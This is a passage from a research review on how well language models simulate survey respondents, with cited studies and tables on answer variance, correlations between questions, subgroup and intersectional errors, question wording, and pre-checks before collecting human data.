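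Researchers have known about the lack of variety since at least 2024, when Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated members of a group differed less from one another than its real members did (cited in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*). Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, add that the study's totals for the whole sample were accurate but its links between people's traits and their opinions were not. They complain that later work has mostly cited the study as a success.

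Too little variety in simulated answers is a problem even for a researcher who only uses them to plan a survey of real people. The number of respondents needed to detect a given change in opinion is proportional to the variance of the answers. If the simulated answers have half the standard deviation of real ones, the researcher will plan for only a quarter of the respondents needed.

### Links between answers

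Suppose half the public supports a carbon tax and half supports stricter gun laws. Two simulations get both shares exactly right:

| | Support both | Carbon tax only | Gun laws only | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real public | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.6 |
| Simulation A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Simulation B | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | −0.6 |

The correlation here is (share who support both − 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.25, where 0.5 × 0.5 is the share expected to support both if the two opinions were unrelated. Both simulations would get a perfect score on any measure that treats the questions separately. But a party using them to estimate how many voters would welcome a platform with both policies would get 25% or 10% instead of 40%.

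Percentages that a model writes for one question at a time contain no information about how answers to different questions are linked. To check these links, a researcher needs each simulated person's answers to several questions. The researcher then calculates the correlation for every pair of questions, once for real people and once for simulated ones, and compares the two lists. Correlating the lists shows whether the same pairs go together in both groups. The root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference, shows whether the links are equally strong.

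*Beyond Marginal Distributions* applied this check to two ways of steering the small Phi-3 model towards ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One was a persona prompt. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of a particular group answer questions. On 193 World Values Survey questions, OpinionGPT's shares were closer to the real ones for eight of the ten groups. The personas' answers varied too little, while OpinionGPT's often varied more than real people's. The links, which leave out 18 questions without ordered answers, were poor for both:

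| Compared with the real links | Correlation | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Real averages, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| One half of the respondents against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 |

The method that matched the response shares more closely was worse at reproducing which questions go together, although the strength of its links between questions was slightly closer to the human data. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, OpinionGPT's correlation fell to −0.018 and the persona prompts' correlation rose to 0.240.

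These are links between group averages, because no simulated individual answered more than one question. They show, for example, whether groups that value religion more also trust the government more, but a pattern across groups may not hold among the individuals in them. There were only ten groups, some of which overlap, so the results are weak evidence about larger models or other populations.

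To approximate individual respondents, Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked a model 143 World Values Survey questions in each conversation. He treated each conversation as one respondent, correlated the answers across conversations, and combined the differences between the model's correlations and a country's into one number, the *self-correlation distance*. Between pairs of real countries, this distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

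Of the four small models tested, Mistral 7B came closest to Americans' average answers when it reasoned before answering. Its mean squared difference of 0.022 was similar to the difference between two Western countries. But its self-correlation distance from Americans, which compares how answers to different questions correlate, was 1.62, far more than between any two countries in the comparison, including the United States and Iran. Its answers were too strongly correlated, as if every respondent held one of a few complete ideologies. When Mistral gave only a number without reasoning first, its averages were further from Americans' (0.041) but its correlations were closer (1.17). Across all the models, countries and languages, set-ups that matched the averages better tended to match the correlations worse.

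Part of the distance could be noise. The surveys had at least 1,200 respondents per country, while Libovický recommends dozens of conversations per model. With 50 conversations, two unrelated questions would typically have a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative, by chance. Splitting the conversations in half and comparing the halves would show how much of the distance noise explains. The models also had no personas, so their conversations differed only through random token choice. There is little reason to expect those differences to resemble the differences between Americans.

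### Subgroups

Errors about different groups can cancel out in the total. Shor and colleagues had a wide range of models answer 30 policy questions as respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. The table gives the median error in support for a policy, in percentage points:

| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 27.1 |
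| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10.4 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 24.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash had one of the smallest errors for the whole sample but one of the largest within the parties. GPT-4.1 nano was worse overall but had the smallest party errors when Shor and colleagues weighted the parties by size. Anyone choosing a model by its overall error would have picked the wrong one for studying partisans. Every model except GPT-5 mini had its largest error for Republicans.

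The likely cause is stereotyping by party. To test for it, Shor and colleagues predicted people's answers from traits such as party, race and age, did the same for the simulated answers, and compared the weight of each trait in the two cases. The language models relied heavily on party on every issue and used the other traits much less accurately.

They also conclude that the models do much worse on rare groups, such as Black Republicans. Their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model for which they list such groups, are more mixed. Its average error was 26.9 points for Black Republicans and 29.0 for white Republicans, so the error was no larger for the rarer group. But it found the majority side on only half the issues for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for white Republicans. The sample had only 121 Black Republicans, so some of those majorities are uncertain.

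Even the order of a persona's details affected the results. Shor and colleagues, again using GPT-3.5 Turbo, shuffled the details 100 times for 200 people without changing the information. Across the shuffles, support for allowing abortion only in cases such as rape or incest ranged from 21% to 41%. Running one fixed order 100 times would show how much of that range comes from ordinary randomness.

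*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* looks at how models combine traits. Suppose Black adults support a policy 10 points more than average and Republicans support it 20 points less. If the two differences add up, Black Republicans will be 10 points below average. The study found that real opinion approximately follows this rule across every group of at least 20 people in 15 Pew surveys, but simulated opinion does not. In 75% to 82% of the groups defined by two traits, one trait alone explained the simulated answers better than the sum of both, as if a Black Republican were just a Republican. A third trait added almost nothing. The eight models tended to ignore race and religion, which had the strongest effects on real people's opinions. Adding traits to a persona may therefore do little to restore variety.

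Among real people, the effect of one trait sometimes depends on another. In the December 2024 survey that Kim and colleagues used, white and Hispanic women were more concerned about climate change than men of the same group, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. In the models' answers, women were more concerned than men in all three groups. Relative to men, the models understated white women's concern by 3.0 points on a 100-point scale and overstated Black women's by 4.2 points. Averaged over everyone, they understated women's relative concern by 2.1 points, which hides the opposite error for Black women.

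The sample had only 105 Black respondents, and the figure of 4.2 points is just two standard errors from zero. The evidence is even weaker for the study's most striking result, that the models understated the concern of very conservative Black men by 19 points and overstated that of very conservative Black women by 5. If very conservative people were as common among Black respondents as in the whole sample, there were only about ten very conservative Black men and women combined.

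Kim and colleagues describe the overall pattern as compression, in which the models overstate the concern of unconcerned groups and understate that of concerned ones. Very conservative people are an exception, because they are presumably among the least concerned Americans, yet the models understated their concern by 7.7 points relative to moderates. Some errors also differed in direction between models. Relative to moderates, Llama 3 overstated the concern of conservatives by 7.5 points and GPT-5 understated it by 2.7, so an average of the two would show a smaller error than either.

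The check has to use the same personas as the simulation. When Kim and colleagues gave the models only a person's gender, the models overstated women's concern relative to men's by 13.5 points, the opposite of the error with full personas. Scores for single traits can also miss a reversal like the one among Black respondents. To find it, a researcher can calculate the gap between women and men within each racial group, then see whether the gap varies across groups in the same way for real and simulated people. This takes a large survey because the groups being compared are small.

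### The form of the question

A result can depend heavily on the form of a question. In Barmettler's Swiss study, models sided with the left on the Smartvote questionnaire but with parties nearer the centre on referendums. All 66 models that answered the questionnaire fell in a narrow region left of the average of 184 elected members of parliament. The results for the 48 referendums cover only eight leading models.

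On the questionnaire, those eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referendums, they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points. The average correlation between a party's position from left to right and its agreement with the models was −0.77 on the questionnaire and 0.34 on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire also didn't predict whether it sided with the left or the right on the referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

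Barmettler favors the explanation that Smartvote asks about general proposals, while the referendums concern specific bills with costs. A model might support a proposal in principle and still reject a bill that puts it into practice. Two of his models also tended to vote No in general, which lowers their agreement with left-wing parties because those parties recommend change more often. The two comparisons differ in other ways too. Smartvote offers four answers and a referendum two, and Barmettler compared the models with individual politicians on Smartvote but with official party recommendations on the referendums.

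Remembering the referendum results could also explain the models' move to the centre, though Barmettler argues that it couldn't. The referendums took place between 2021 and 2026, and GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side on 97.9% of them. A model that repeated past results would agree most with the parties that usually win, and in Switzerland those tend to be near the centre. Barmettler's better evidence against this explanation is that models matched the results of referendums held after their release about as often as those of earlier ones, though for two of the models that comparison rests on eight referendums each.

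The gap can be wider when a model gives advice than when it answers a questionnaire. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models with standard questionnaires about personality and about values such as benevolence and power. They then took 104 real requests from chatbot conversations and advice columns, each with five ready-made replies, and calculated how likely each model was to give each reply. Earlier research had linked the replies to values and personality traits by asking 681 people how closely each reply resembled their own thinking.

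Two questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaires and the replies was only about 0.3. For personality, the correlation was 0.77 between questionnaires and 0.11 to 0.26 between questionnaires and replies. Among people, questionnaire answers did help predict which replies a person identified with.

Song and colleagues suspected that models detect what a questionnaire measures and answer accordingly, so they rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the personality questionnaire, the intended traits explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers before the rewrite and 24% after it. On the values questionnaire, the share fell from 53% to 43%, which could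 be chance.

Their test of personas matters most for simulated surveys. They told seven models to adopt personas, such as being over 80 or right-wing, and compared the resulting changes in values with real differences from the European Social Survey. Their similarity measure is 1 when two sets of changes point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Similarity averaged 0.60 on the longer values questionnaire and −0.03 on the replies. For right-wing personas, it was 0.70 on the questionnaire and −0.69 on the replies, so the replies moved away from the values of real right-wing people.

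This is an imperfect test of conversation because the models did not write the replies themselves, although the replies were plausible. When the researchers mixed the five replies with ten that the model had written, the most likely of the five typically ranked fourth out of 15. The test also covers broad values, not opinions on policy. It is still a good reason to doubt that a persona that answers multiple-choice questions realistically will do equally well in a simulated interview or focus group.

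Researchers can check for this by asking the model about the same issues in at least two forms, such as a general statement and a specific proposal, and comparing its answers to each form with those of people who answered the same form. If they plan to interview the simulated people, one of the forms should be an open conversation.

### Tests to run before collecting human data

All of these checks need human answers, which are expensive to collect for a new subject. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose three cheaper tests that can rule out a model beforehand:

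1. Ask the model for the opinion of each group and of the average person. The average has to lie between the groups. If men would rate something 3 and women 5, an average of 6 is impossible.
2. Send the same prompts to successive versions of the model. Large changes after a minor update mean that at least one version was wrong, unless opinion itself has changed.
3. Before looking at the answers, write down where the groups should differ and where they should agree. Include some questions on which nobody could disagree.

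They applied these tests to the task of deciding which claims fact-checkers should examine first. Models rated how harmful each of 160 claims could be to particular groups, answering as men, as women and from a neutral point of view. Mistral Large failed the first test on all four divisive topics, with each of four wordings for the neutral view. GPT-3.5 passed it only on abortion. Llama 3 passed it on claims about Black Americans and, with some wordings, on claims about illegal immigration.

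When answering as a man, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 rated claims about Black Americans about two points higher than the June version did. Even its ratings of harmless claims, such as that a circle is round, had shifted slightly by January 2024. For the third test, Neumann and colleagues expected men and women to differ on claims about abortion and to agree on the harmless ones. All three versions of GPT-3.5 and Amazon's Titan produced gender differences on both kinds of claim, while GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral Large produced no significant difference on either. None of the models passed all three tests.

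These models are now old, and the tests are more useful for ruling out a model than for confirming that it is accurate. A model's estimate for the average person can fall between its estimates for men and women even when all three are wrong. A model can also pass the third test by reproducing a stereotype. Someone who expected women to be more worried about climate change than men would have approved the answers that Kim and colleagues collected, including those for Black Americans, among whom men were actually more worried. A model that passes should therefore still be compared with real respondents, and the sample should include enough people from the groups whose opinions the researcher is least sure how to predict.
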